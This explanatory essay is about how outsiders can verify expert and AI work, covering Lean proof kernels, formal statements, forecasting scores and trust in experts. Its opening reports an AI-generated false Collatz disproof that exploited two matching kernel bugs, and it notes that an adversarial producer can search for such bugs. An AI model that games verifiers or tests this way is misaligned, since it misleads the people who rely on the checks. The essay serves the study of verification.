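The kernel is itself software, and in July 2026 it accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar had used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to inspect one part of a certain kind of definition. Someone could use this gap to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report.

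A second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey had written independently, should have caught the false proof. But Kumar had run a version that was a week out of date and had a different bug. The proof put an expression that the old nanoda would accept in exactly the place that Lean's kernel didn't inspect. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

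Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a harsh lesson from this in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic: he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura thinks the second kernel still helped, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs at once. Both can be right, since an honest author is very unlikely to stumble on two matching bugs, but an adversarial producer who knows which kernels the verifier will run can search for them.

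In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner writes that he has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. He still built con-leche, a kernel with a formal proof of its soundness. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), that guarantee depends on Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof, on the consistency of ordinary set theory, and on the compiler that translates con-leche's code into a program a computer can run. The compiler might have bugs, so Breitner also used AI to produce a version in another programming language, as the same bug is unlikely to exist in both.

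Claude wrote con-leche and its soundness proof under Breitner's supervision. Sutherland and Rubinstein also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their checks. So Claude, which found most of the Riemann proof, also helped to test it. An editor would be troubled if a person helped to referee their own proof. The overlap matters less here because other kernels, including Bailey's nanoda, also accepted the proof, and volunteers who compiled the code themselves all obtained the same exported proof.

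### What the theorem states

Buzzard's first question is about *statement fidelity*, whether a formal statement matches what people meant by the informal question. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes it in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers. The code compiles and looks right, but the formal statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

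Nobody could prove that version, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had added the condition that a is less than 0, the theorem would be true but worthless, because no natural number is less than 0, and the kernel would accept a proof of a line or two.

A successful proof can be evidence that the definitions in its statement are right. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list, and he considers the proof the strongest evidence that they are right. If the code defined one of those groups wrongly, the real group would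 probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This reasoning works only for mistakes that make a theorem harder or impossible to prove.

People had already settled on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added it to Mathlib twenty months before Alpöge's release. The statement is that if zeta is 0 at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or any of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are excluded because they are the well-understood zeros. The number 1 is excluded because zeta has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

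Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition. The people who wrote it had also used the same theory to prove a classical theorem about primes, which would have been difficult with a wrong definition of zeta. They wrote it before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make a proof work. Some Lean users saw the need for such care in advance. In December 2025, a participant in a Zulip Chat Archive (2025) discussion asked the community to think seriously about how to specify target theorems, so that people could tell whether a person or an AI system had really proved them.

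Alpöge's release also proves a generalised hypothesis about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. It uses its own statements for this, so someone had to read them afresh. Rubinstein published an explanation of why they match what mathematicians mean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* works out the effects of changing them. In two places, replacing "greater than 0" with "at least 0" would let in genuine zeros that break the rule, making the statement false.

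### OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science, each with a complete Lean proof. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the proofs at 20.6 megabytes and the statements, which OpenAI had put in separate files, at 55.6 kilobytes. Someone who trusted Lean's kernel had to read only the statements, about a quarter of one percent of the code.

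Checking the statements was still a lot of work, because they relied on 218 definitions that OpenAI's system had written. For example, a result about the difficulty of a problem on grids of points came with its own definitions of a Turing machine and of NP. To know what the theorem meant, a reader had to compare each of these with the standard definition. OpenAI recorded the development as "agent-reviewed", which Kallel and El Louadi take to mean that no human expert had checked the statements.

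The fourth result led to a public quarrel. Alain Connes had conjectured that, for infinite groups with two properties, a group's von Neumann algebra determines the group. OpenAI's system constructed an infinite family of different groups with the same algebra. Within a day, a critic objected that these groups lacked one of the two properties, which concerns the sizes of certain sets inside the group. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the objection, and other readers found an apparent mistake in the critic's calculations. The critic's institution seemed to exist only as a website, and the text of the objection looked machine-generated. Some people asked language models which side was right.

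A specialist could have settled most of this dispute by reading the statement's 223 lines, including its 22 local definitions, but Kallel and El Louadi found no sign that anyone had done so in the first four weeks. They say that the statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. The theorem claims only that groups with certain properties exist. Since the kernel had accepted the proof, the groups had the property as the file defined it, however anyone built them. The critic could be right only if a definition was wrong or the kernel had a bug. Kallel and El Louadi nonetheless think that reading the statement alone could not resolve the dispute, because it concerned whether the proof's intermediate results applied to the groups in question.

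Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) report in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* that a mathematician named Zhou, with AI assistance, later independently constructed two different groups that have both properties and share an algebra. Zhou's pair disproves Connes's conjecture whether or not OpenAI's definitions are right, but it doesn't reproduce OpenAI's infinite family. For the grid problem, a researcher named Song proved a considerably stronger theorem, which implies OpenAI's conclusion if the two use the same definitions.

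Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments of the ten results and found that no confirmed error in a main result had survived. One reviewer had announced an error in a proof about quantum games. The criticism was correct for the formula the reviewer saw, but that formula differed from OpenAI's because software had dropped a bar over a symbol while extracting text from the PDF, which changed "failure" to "success".

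A formal proof can also accompany a paper without supporting its main claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds more papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4. A reader who saw only that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily believe the kernel had checked the proof of the conjecture.

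### Can a program certify fidelity?

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that formal verification can establish only how formal objects relate to each other. He was writing about programs and the physical machines that run them. A proof may show that a program has some property on paper, but it can't show that the machine on the desk behaves as the paper describes. Kallel and El Louadi apply his argument to mathematics:

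1. To compare a formal statement with an informal question mechanically, a program needs a formal version of the question.
2. Someone then has to know whether that second formal version matches the question.
3. A third version would raise the same problem, so at some point somebody has to judge, without a proof, that a formal text means what people meant.

I find this convincing as an argument that nobody can *prove* statement fidelity. Kallel and El Louadi also conclude that the final judgement must come from a human expert, but that doesn't follow. A language model can compare an English question directly with a Lean definition, much as a mathematician does. Both can make mistakes, and the argument doesn't show which makes more. But someone who relies on the model's reading gives up the kernel's main advantage, because their confidence in the answer again depends on how much they trust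 its source.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that faithfully translating mathematical prose into a formal language is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, because a translator has to resolve ambiguities. A reader may still be able to confirm that one particular definition is right, just as it can be possible to prove that one particular program halts.

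They also found that the Lean proof OpenAI published with its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof still shows that the theorem is true. But it doesn't verify the written argument, so a mathematician who reuses a step from the paper could be repeating a mistake.

The Riemann case fits Fetzer's argument, since people did have to judge what the definition meant. It fits Kallel and El Louadi's economic conclusion less well. They argue that AI systems can produce formal proofs ever more cheaply, while the time an expert needs to audit each statement stays roughly constant. If the experts in a field have 200 hours a year to spare and an audit takes 40, they can audit five results a year, however many arrive. But experts had to vet zeta's definition only once, and their work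 now serves every theorem that uses the definition. Kallel and El Louadi themselves recommend using library definitions wherever they exist.

This saving depends on keeping the library trustworthy. Axiom's statement uses Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library that had over 3 million lines in October 2026, more than Mathlib. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues are generally optimistic about AI in mathematics but fear that a rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. New research also often needs new definitions, which nobody can vet years ahead.

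### Specifications for software

Programmers can use proof assistants to show that software meets a *specification*, a formal statement of what it should do. These proofs used to take experts years. The team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent 20 person-years on it. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found.

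One of these proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error. It applies only to programs that do one thing at a time, with inputs up to a set size. A company whose software handles several tasks at once or receives larger inputs would have to notice that the theorem doesn't cover that software. The company would also need to know that a program can avoid every memory error and still send customers' passwords to the wrong address.

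Who can check a specification depends on the property it describes. "No memory errors" means much the same for every program, so specialists can define it once and others can reuse the definition, as mathematicians do with zeta. A payroll program needs its own specification, covering overtime, sick leave and tax. The best person to check it may be an accountant, who couldn't have written the program and probably can't read the formal language either. In the podcast interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), de Moura discusses the growing importance of specifications as AI writes more of the code. If an AI system also writes the specification, the accountant needs a reliable translation of it, like the company director with the Japanese contract.

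### Proofs without readers

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes reliable through a social process in which people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it. They thought proofs about programs would be too long and tedious to go through this process, so nobody would have good reason to believe them. The Riemann proof is a strong counterexample. The Lean and Mathlib communities accepted it within about a day, when nobody could have read more than a tiny part of it. People had already made the kernel and the library reliable by reading, doubting and using them for years, so the proof itself did not need to go through the same process.

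Mathematicians can be certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing why it is true or whether the method would work on other problems. Torres cites a post in which Terence Tao ranks three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they are. A readable proof about an equation for fluids ranks first, followed by a readable but incomplete proof about a related equation. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, was the least understood by this measure, even though people could check it most thoroughly.

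Mathematicians immediately began trying to understand the announced proof. Within two days, Rubinstein had posted a 265-page working draft of a guide, written with three AI systems. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other claims but fully proves none of them. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into fourteen components and links each to the Lean code. Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. By contrast, when a geometry result found by an OpenAI model in May was announced, five mathematicians published a readable version the same day.

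The program committee of STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under its new experimental rules, authors may submit at most five papers, which become public under their names, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining it. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. A good video is evidence that the author understands the paper, which the kernel can't test. It is weaker evidence that the paper is correct, and Alpöge might have struggled in November to make a good video about a correct proof.

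## Judging work by its results

Most expert work has no formal version for a proof kernel to check, but people can often run an outcome test, judging the work by what it does in use. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can find the better of two players by having them play fifty games and counting the wins. A town council can park loaded lorries on a new bridge and measure whether it sags further than the contract allows, even if no councillor can follow the engineer's calculations. After an election, anybody can compare the result with the forecast.

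None of these people has to understand the producer's method, because a serious enough mistake in the method will affect the result. But a test reveals the mistake only if the effect appears during the test. For example, a bridge that holds twelve lorries on a calm day may still fail in a gale.

### Wei's five conditions

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify. Among his examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size is at the easy extreme, and inventing a diet, such as eating only bison and broccoli, is at the hard extreme. Forecasting falls somewhere between them.

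| Condition | Packing hexagons | Forecasting | Inventing a diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees which solutions are good | Yes | Yes, if the question is precise | Partly, since people want different things from a diet |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | The arithmetic does, but the event may be months away | No, it takes years |
| One can check many solutions at once | Yes | Yes, any number of people can answer the same question | Only with a huge trial |
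| The result follows quality closely (low noise) | Yes | No, good forecasters can be unlucky | No, people differ and cheat on diets |
| The check can rank solutions from better to worse | Yes, by size | Yes, by score | Yes, for example by blood pressure |

Wei is mainly interested in training AI, and his "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is in these ways, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Someone checking a single finished piece of work doesn't need all of these conditions. Alperen Keles, who writes about software verification, gives the example of splitting a number into its prime factors. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors, but the check doesn't show how wrong a wrong answer is. This is a serious obstacle for a system learning by trial and error, but not for someone checking one answer.

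None of the five conditions covers how much the verifier has to know. A check that takes seconds or minutes can still need an expert, as with the reviser's twenty minutes on a term from insurance law.

### Passing the test and failing the purpose

Wei also leaves out the condition that producers must not be able to pass the test with work that lacks the quality it is meant to measure. This matters whenever they badly want to pass. Of Wei's conditions, low noise comes closest to covering this, but a test result that tracks quality closely in ordinary work can stop doing so once producers optimize for the test.

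Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars. Their software detected the official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls while it ran. The test met Wei's conditions rather well, except that it took longer than a few seconds. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where the software didn't detect a test.

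A programmer who knows which inputs a customer will try can pass the customer's test by storing the right outputs for only those inputs. The customer's best defence is to choose inputs the programmer can't predict, which is also why the verifier in sum-check picks random numbers. Whether a test has failed can also depend on its purpose. A chess player who secretly uses a computer does win games, so the results mislead only someone who wanted to know how well the person plays.

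### Scoring a forecast

The *Brier score* is a common way to score forecasts of events that either happen or don't. For each question, the scorer takes the forecaster's probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the difference. The Brier score is the average of these squared differences. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

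Suppose Ruth and Omar answer the same five questions:

| Event | Happened? | Ruth | Penalty | Omar | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The central bank cuts rates | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.01 |
| The minister resigns | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| The rail strike ends by Friday | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |
| The champions lose on Saturday | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| The merger closes in June | No | 40% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.81 |
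| Average | | | 0.074 | | 0.17 |

Omar was closer on four of the five questions, but Ruth has the better score because he was badly overconfident about the merger. Anyone who can do basic arithmetic could work this out without knowing anything about banks or mergers.

Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score by misreporting what they believe. If Ruth thinks an event has probability p and announces r instead, the penalty she should expect is

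p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when r equals p. If she believes 70%, for example, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.25 for saying 90%.

She could still improve her score by choosing easy questions. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. A score therefore means little until other people have answered the same questions. Although scoring takes no skill, writing the questions takes some, because they must be hard enough to separate good forecasters from bad ones and precise enough that nobody can argue about the answers.

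### Professionals against bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus has used this kind of test to compare AI systems with professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions about events such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined the professionals' answers into one team forecast and the ten best bots' answers into another. It picked those bots by their results on the other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions.

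On Metaculus's scale, zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. As with Ruth and Omar, counting wins gives a different impression from adding up scores, because the professionals did better on 64% of the questions but many of the bots' wins were larger.

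The summer comparison was even closer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a score of −0.26, far too small a difference to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten bots.

Results on a separate benchmark, ForecastBench, are similar. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the AI model GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 there in October 2025, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records (lower scores are better). By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put AI models about level with superforecasters.

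Results like these can persuade people who had reasons to think a method wouldn't work. Robert de Neufville, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), had argued a year earlier that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting. He changed his mind, citing their recent results in forecasting and their solutions to open problems in mathematics. (He works with an AI forecasting company, so he isn't a neutral observer.)

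But the scores don't show why a forecaster does well. Metaculus published the builder's description of the winning bot, which lists the news services and AI models the bot used, but warned readers not to treat any of this as the cause of its success. Someone deciding whether to trust the bot on a new kind of question would want to know the cause.

### How many results it takes

Suppose one garage fixes a van at the first attempt 70% of the time and another manages 60%. A delivery company with no mechanics on its staff sends its broken vans to the two garages at random and counts the successes. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a statistical test that would wrongly report a difference between two equally good garages only 5% of the time. The number of repairs it needs at each garage is

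n = (1.96√(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84√(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4))² / 0.1² ≈ 356.

The 1.96 comes from the 5%, the 0.84 from the 80%, and 0.65 is the average of the two success rates. Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of repairs needed, so telling 70% from 65% would take nearly 1,400 repairs at each garage.

A large delivery company may have 712 breakdowns to compare, but a motorist who needs two repairs a year would take 356 years to reach that number. An experienced mechanic could probably learn more by watching each garage do a few repairs, since a mechanic can see a badly fitted part even if the van starts. So outsiders can make up for a lack of skill with a large number of cases, but patients choosing a surgeon or companies buying one large computer system usually don't have enough.

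Giving both producers the same cases helps, because neither gets easier ones. Metaculus gave both teams the same questions, but 99 questions were still too few to show which team was better. If the true gap were the 1.25 points that Metaculus measured in the spring, and scores varied as much as they did then, it would take about 1,650 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

### Websites that work

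Wei's example of work that outsiders can check is a website like Instagram. He says a team of engineers needs years to write one, but any layperson can quickly verify whether it works properly. Users can check much of what they care about, for example by uploading a photo and seeing whether it appears. But ordinary users never find out whether the site keeps strangers out, as it should, because they never try to break in.

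In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs about three quarters of the web, fixed two critical security flaws. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes one of them. If a request ran out of memory at a particular moment, PHP could keep half-prepared data and later use it as if it were finished. Under the right conditions, attackers could then run their own code on the server without logging in. Websites with the flaw still loaded normally, so visitors had no reason to suspect anything.

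Experts hadn't been able to settle the matter either. *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026) cites a BBC report that researchers had suspected a flaw in 2024 but couldn't work out how to exploit it. AI-assisted research eventually produced a method. Details leaked before the planned announcement, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the fix.

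The number of such flaws published each year more than doubled from 2025 to 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November 2026 and that another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that the monthly number rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) cites VulnCheck as saying that researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI. The 2025 count was therefore probably lower in large part because people searched less hard, since software is unlikely to have become twice as bad in a year.

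VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published flaws. That is somewhat reassuring for a company that cares only about actual break-ins. But a company that relied on break-ins to reveal its flaws would never learn about most of them, and would learn about the rest only after attackers had exploited them.

Fixing flaws can also make software look worse to its users. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator within about a week in November, apparently because organisations were rushing to install fixes. Users noticed the outages immediately, though most would never have noticed the flaws being fixed.

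A website's owner can hire people to attack it. If they get in and show the owner customers' passwords, the owner needs no expertise to see that the site is insecure. If they fail, the failure is more reassuring the more skilled they are, but the owner may be unable to judge their skill.

### Who writes the test

Wei notes that people can make work easier to check by preparing in advance. Anyone with an answer key can mark a mathematics competition, and anyone with thorough tests can check a program by running them. Marking the work then takes less skill, but writing the key or the tests may take a lot. Keles doubts that two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system, because they would have different ideas of what counts as correct.

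Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measured how well AI models judge solutions to programming problems and how well they write tests for them. For 164 problems, the researchers collected 2,464 attempted solutions, of which 1,560 passed a demanding set of reference tests. The models first judged individual solutions. They then wrote their own tests from each problem's description, and the researchers ran the solutions through those tests.

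Models from the Qwen2.5 family judged fairly well, scoring between 0.74 and 0.90 on F1, a measure that equals 1 when a judge accepts every correct solution and no wrong ones. But their tests accepted only 19 to 42% of the correct solutions while catching at least 94% of the wrong ones, so in this report's terms the tests were fairly sound but very incomplete.

The tests usually ran without crashing. For one model examined more closely, 115 of 164 sets of tests ran but rejected a correct reference solution, because the model had worked out the wrong output for an input it chose. Some tests also checked for made-up requirements, such as an error for inputs that the description never mentioned. A customer who trusted these tests would send good work back and might blame the programmer.

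Models had trouble even with very simple rules. Chen and colleagues gave them fifteen words and asked for all the words that fit a rule, such as containing a double letter. The largest Qwen2.5 model scored 0.77 when it classified the words one at a time and 0.48 when it listed the matches. When the researchers planted mistakes in answer keys, models detected wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can question an entry on the list, but has to think of a missing answer before noticing its absence. The translator's dropped exception in clause 14 is hard to spot for the same reason.

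More capable models did better, though not consistently. When GPT-5.1 had time to reason before answering, it became almost as good at listing words as at judging them, but the tests it wrote for programs didn't improve. Reasoning time helped Claude Opus 4.8 a great deal, but Opus was still better at judging programs than at writing tests for them. Newer models may have narrowed the gap further. The experiments don't show whether human experts have the same weakness.

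Chen and colleagues found that they could remove most of the bad tests by running each set on a solution they already knew to be correct and discarding the set if it rejected that solution. The remaining tests wrongly rejected at most 5% of other correct solutions, compared with 58 to 92% before, although the rate rose somewhat for solutions written by different families of models. Only 5 to 39% of the sets survived, but the researchers could repair many of the others by running the correct solution and copying its outputs into the tests, which multiplied the number of usable sets by between 3 and 11. Both methods require a correct solution to start with, however, and the researchers acknowledge that getting one may be the whole problem.

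## Judging the expert instead of the work

An outsider who can't follow or test a piece of work may still learn something about the person who produced it. The director who can't read the Japanese contract can ask where the translator trained and whether other clients' contracts have ended in disputes. Plato's Socrates thought that only someone who knew medicine could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Modern philosophers mostly accept that people have to trust experts anyway, but disagree about how well people can choose which experts to trust.

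### Believing without the evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) begins with things he believes without having evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could investigate any one of these beliefs, but not all of them in one lifetime.

Hardwig's solution is that a layperson can have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons. If a patient knows that a doctor is an authority on cancer, the patient can rationally believe her when she says that laetrile, an alternative remedy, doesn't cure it. The patient doesn't need to have seen the studies or be able to understand them. Hardwig grants that this is an odd kind of reason, because it concerns the doctor rather than the drug. Hearing about the studies doesn't make the case against laetrile any stronger.

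He concludes that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. A layperson may raise an objection, but only experts can tell whether it is good, so the layperson may have to accept that it fails while still finding it convincing.

Experts are in the same position for much of their own work. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the group that analysed a third of it spent about 60 more. Many of the authors wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. No individual could have produced this paper. If only a peer can verify expert work, only another large team could verify it, and its members would have to trust one another.

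Hardwig doubts that laypeople can choose experts well. They might expose the most obvious quacks by asking the right questions, but they would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm that a doctor is incompetent. They can ask other doctors, but that extends their dependence on experts. He accepts that they may refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or dishonest. Accusations of bias or dishonesty matter less among peers, who can test the argument itself.

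### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks that laypeople can sometimes do better. He considers somebody who has to choose between two experts who contradict each other, and discusses five kinds of evidence that might help:

| Evidence | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more | Outsiders can't judge whether the rebuttals are true, and a well-coached witness can sound better informed |
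| Agreement from other experts | Each independent opinion adds weight | Opinions that people copied from one another add none |
| Other experts' appraisals, including degrees and licences | Outsiders can often look them up | They are only as good as the people who award them |
| Interests and biases | Outsiders can often find out who paid for a study | Both experts may have something to gain, or a whole field may share a bias |
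| Track record | A long run of right answers is unlikely to be luck | Outsiders can seldom get the record, and a juror can't go out and look for it |

To illustrate bias, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove bias, since companies may mostly fund research on drugs they already expect to do well.

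Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Outsiders can check them, he argues, even if they couldn't judge the expert's answers when they were given, because a claim can be beyond outsiders at one time and obvious to them later. In 2000 it took an astronomer to say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to tell. A driver who couldn't have diagnosed a fault can see that the car starts after the repair. Someone who keeps getting such questions right, especially questions with thousands of possible answers, must have some way of knowing.

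This tests a person by the outcomes of their work. Once a few experts have passed, outsiders can place some trust in the people those experts trained or recommend.

### Five experts or one

Counting the experts on each side is appealing because it takes no knowledge of the subject. Goldman shows when it works by comparing how likely experts are to endorse a claim if it is true with how likely they are to do so if it is false. An endorsement should multiply the odds that the claim is true by the ratio of the first likelihood to the second.

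Suppose each of five experts says "true" with probability 0.8 when a claim is true and 0.3 when it is false. One endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. If all five reach their opinions independently and all say "true", they multiply the odds by

(0.8/0.3)⁵ ≈ 135.

Somebody who started with even odds should now be more than 99% confident. But if four of the experts repeat what the first said, the five together multiply the odds by only 2.7, and the same person should be about 73% confident.

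A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Even an expert who goes along with a colleague only 40% of the time adds no evidence by agreeing if that rate is the same whether the colleague is right or wrong.

Real experts are usually somewhere in between. Suppose each of the other four copies the first expert half the time and otherwise forms an independent opinion. If the claim is true and the first expert has endorsed it, each of the four will endorse it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it is false, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. Each of their endorsements then multiplies the odds by only about 1.4, and all five endorsements together multiply them by about 10.

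A minority can therefore have the better evidence. If ten experts say "true" because they follow one leader, and three who worked independently say "false", someone who started with even odds should think the claim about 16 times more likely to be false than true. Goldman says he wouldn't advise a layperson to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their movement's leaders.

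In the main reply to Goldman, the philosopher John Pollock held that people may treat a factor as irrelevant if they have no reason to think otherwise. Laypeople who know of no connection between two experts could therefore treat them as independent and count both. Goldman answered that people in the same field very often share teachers or other influences, and that laypeople can know this in general even if they know nothing about the two experts.

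Goldman seems right that experts shouldn't be assumed to be independent by default, but assuming that they all copy one another would also be a mistake. An outsider can often find out how they reached their opinions. Two laboratories that ran separate experiments are at least partly independent, and so is a critic who looked hard for flaws in a colleague's argument. Even a devoted follower can provide some evidence if they chose their leader carefully. If four surgeons send their own families to a fifth and accept whatever she tells them, their choice of her is strong evidence of her skill, even though their agreement with her diagnosis adds little evidence that it is correct.

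### The sociologist who talked like a physicist

Some outsiders learn a field by talking to the people in it. From the mid-1990s, the sociologist Harry Collins spent about ten years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space from events such as colliding stars. He went to nearly all their conferences and workshops and learned to discuss technical questions with them over lunch, although he couldn't do a calculation or help build a detector.

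Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, use the term *interactional expertise* for fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practise it. They contrast it with *contributory expertise*, which practitioners have. They claim that people can acquire interactional expertise through conversation alone, and that it can enable them to make technical judgements as well as practitioners do. The strongest form of their hypothesis is that no language-only test could tell the two kinds of expert apart. They call this a bold conjecture and admit that they didn't really believe it when they began testing it on blind people, who had to answer questions as if they could see. To their surprise, they didn't find a point at which it failed.

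*Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) reports tests of this kind, called imitation games. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes the one Collins took himself. A gravitational-wave physicist sent seven technical questions to Collins and to a fellow physicist in the field. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's, and tried to identify it. Seven couldn't tell, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist.

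With one set of questions and nine judges, this was a small test. It also measured how well Collins could answer questions, whereas a verifier has to judge other people's answers. A second test, in 2015, covered both. A physicist wrote eight new questions, such as how a detector's sensitivity would change at different frequencies if it used ten times the laser power. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Several groups then marked the answers without names, giving each between one and four points. The average totals, out of 32, were:

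| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by Collins | Marked by social scientists who knew his work | Marked by other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 13 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 11 | 20 | 19 |

Collins could separate the specialists from everyone else about as clearly as the specialists could. The social scientists who knew nothing about the field gave everyone roughly the same marks. General training in physics didn't help much. Collins later asked two physicists from another university to mark the answers, and on average they gave the specialists 22 and each of the other groups, including Collins, 18.

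But Collins marked some correct answers as wrong. One question asked what kinds of noise a detector could avoid by being underground and very cold. He thought the main reason for going underground was to avoid the effect of wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the detector's mirrors. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since found the effect was small, and worried more about tiny seismic ripples in the ground. Collins concluded that the physicists were wrong, and discovered his mistake only after making a lot of inquiries. By then he was attending about one meeting a year, and he attributes the mistake to losing touch.

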